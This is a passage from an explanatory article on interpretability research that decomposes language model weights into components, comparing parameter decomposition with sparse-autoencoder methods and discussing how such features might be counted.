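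The decomposition is far from exact. With only the needed components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. When a short search was used to find harmful removals, those removals changed the model's predictions moderately, but the removals found by a search 16 times as long wrecked them. Some components that the method marks as unnecessary therefore still matter in combination. A few components also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was positive and the other when it was negative.

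#### Broad and narrow components

The closest published parallel to Bushnaq's animal example is a pair of components in the second layer. One responds to the word "it", and the other responds more broadly to words that often come before a form of "to be", such as "it" and "there". Both read from the same activation vector. They are weak evidence for the example, though, because they interact with the same third component and have largely the same function.

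Some components are specific to one language. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the author got better results after switching to training only the one component related exclusively to German.

Other components look like conjunctions. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the mechanisms that the same four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. If that component is real, the network itself uses a conjunction of language and layout, so such conjunctions are not always artifacts of the SAE.

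Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested whether components read one thing and write another. In a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings, they found components that complete the Python line "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They swapped what two pairs of components wrote without changing what they read. The model then completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimized for this result, so it is good evidence that the components are real, though short memorized phrases are an easy case.

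#### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed single weight matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. To measure how coherent each component was, they had a language model look at five texts and pick out the one that did not activate the component. Guessing gives a score of 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
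| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD performed at or near chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues ran it themselves, so better tuning might improve its results, but they also tried settings that should have favored it.

Their own method does better partly because it returns to activations. It learns a list of sparse features, as an SAE does, and uses one of those features to switch each weight component on and off. The features must also add up to the activation vector, an assumption that Bushnaq's example gives reason to doubt. The method also omits VPD's removal test, because adding the test gave mixed or worse results. So the version that works on large models would probably struggle with the animals and attributes, and the version designed for such cases has worked well only on small models.

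### How many features are there in the example?

This layer could be said to have 50, 1,000 or 1,050 features. Fifty numbers are enough to rebuild the activation vector, an SAE would probably list the 1,000 animals, and the circuits read 1,050 variables. For a text about one elephant, the corresponding numbers of active features are 50, 1 and 51. All these counts are correct, but only 1,050 is the number of variables the network uses, and no SAE could find this number by rebuilding the activation vector more accurately.

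The limits on how many features a layer can hold don't apply directly to the 1,050 either, since they assume that the features add up to the activation vector. Circuits can read any direction, but the number of available neurons and weights limits how many directions they can read.

Counting components of the weights might give a more stable answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to VPD from half the usual number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders trained on the same model, the number in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the best sign so far that some way of counting can give a stable number for a language model, though this model was small.

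Even if the count is stable, the components can differ between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two full decompositions of this model started from different random weights, the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, in both what they read and what they wrote. The number of components can also exceed the number of features, because ten components could all read the same variable, such as size. Researchers would have to group the components by the variables they read before comparing the count with an SAE's list of features.
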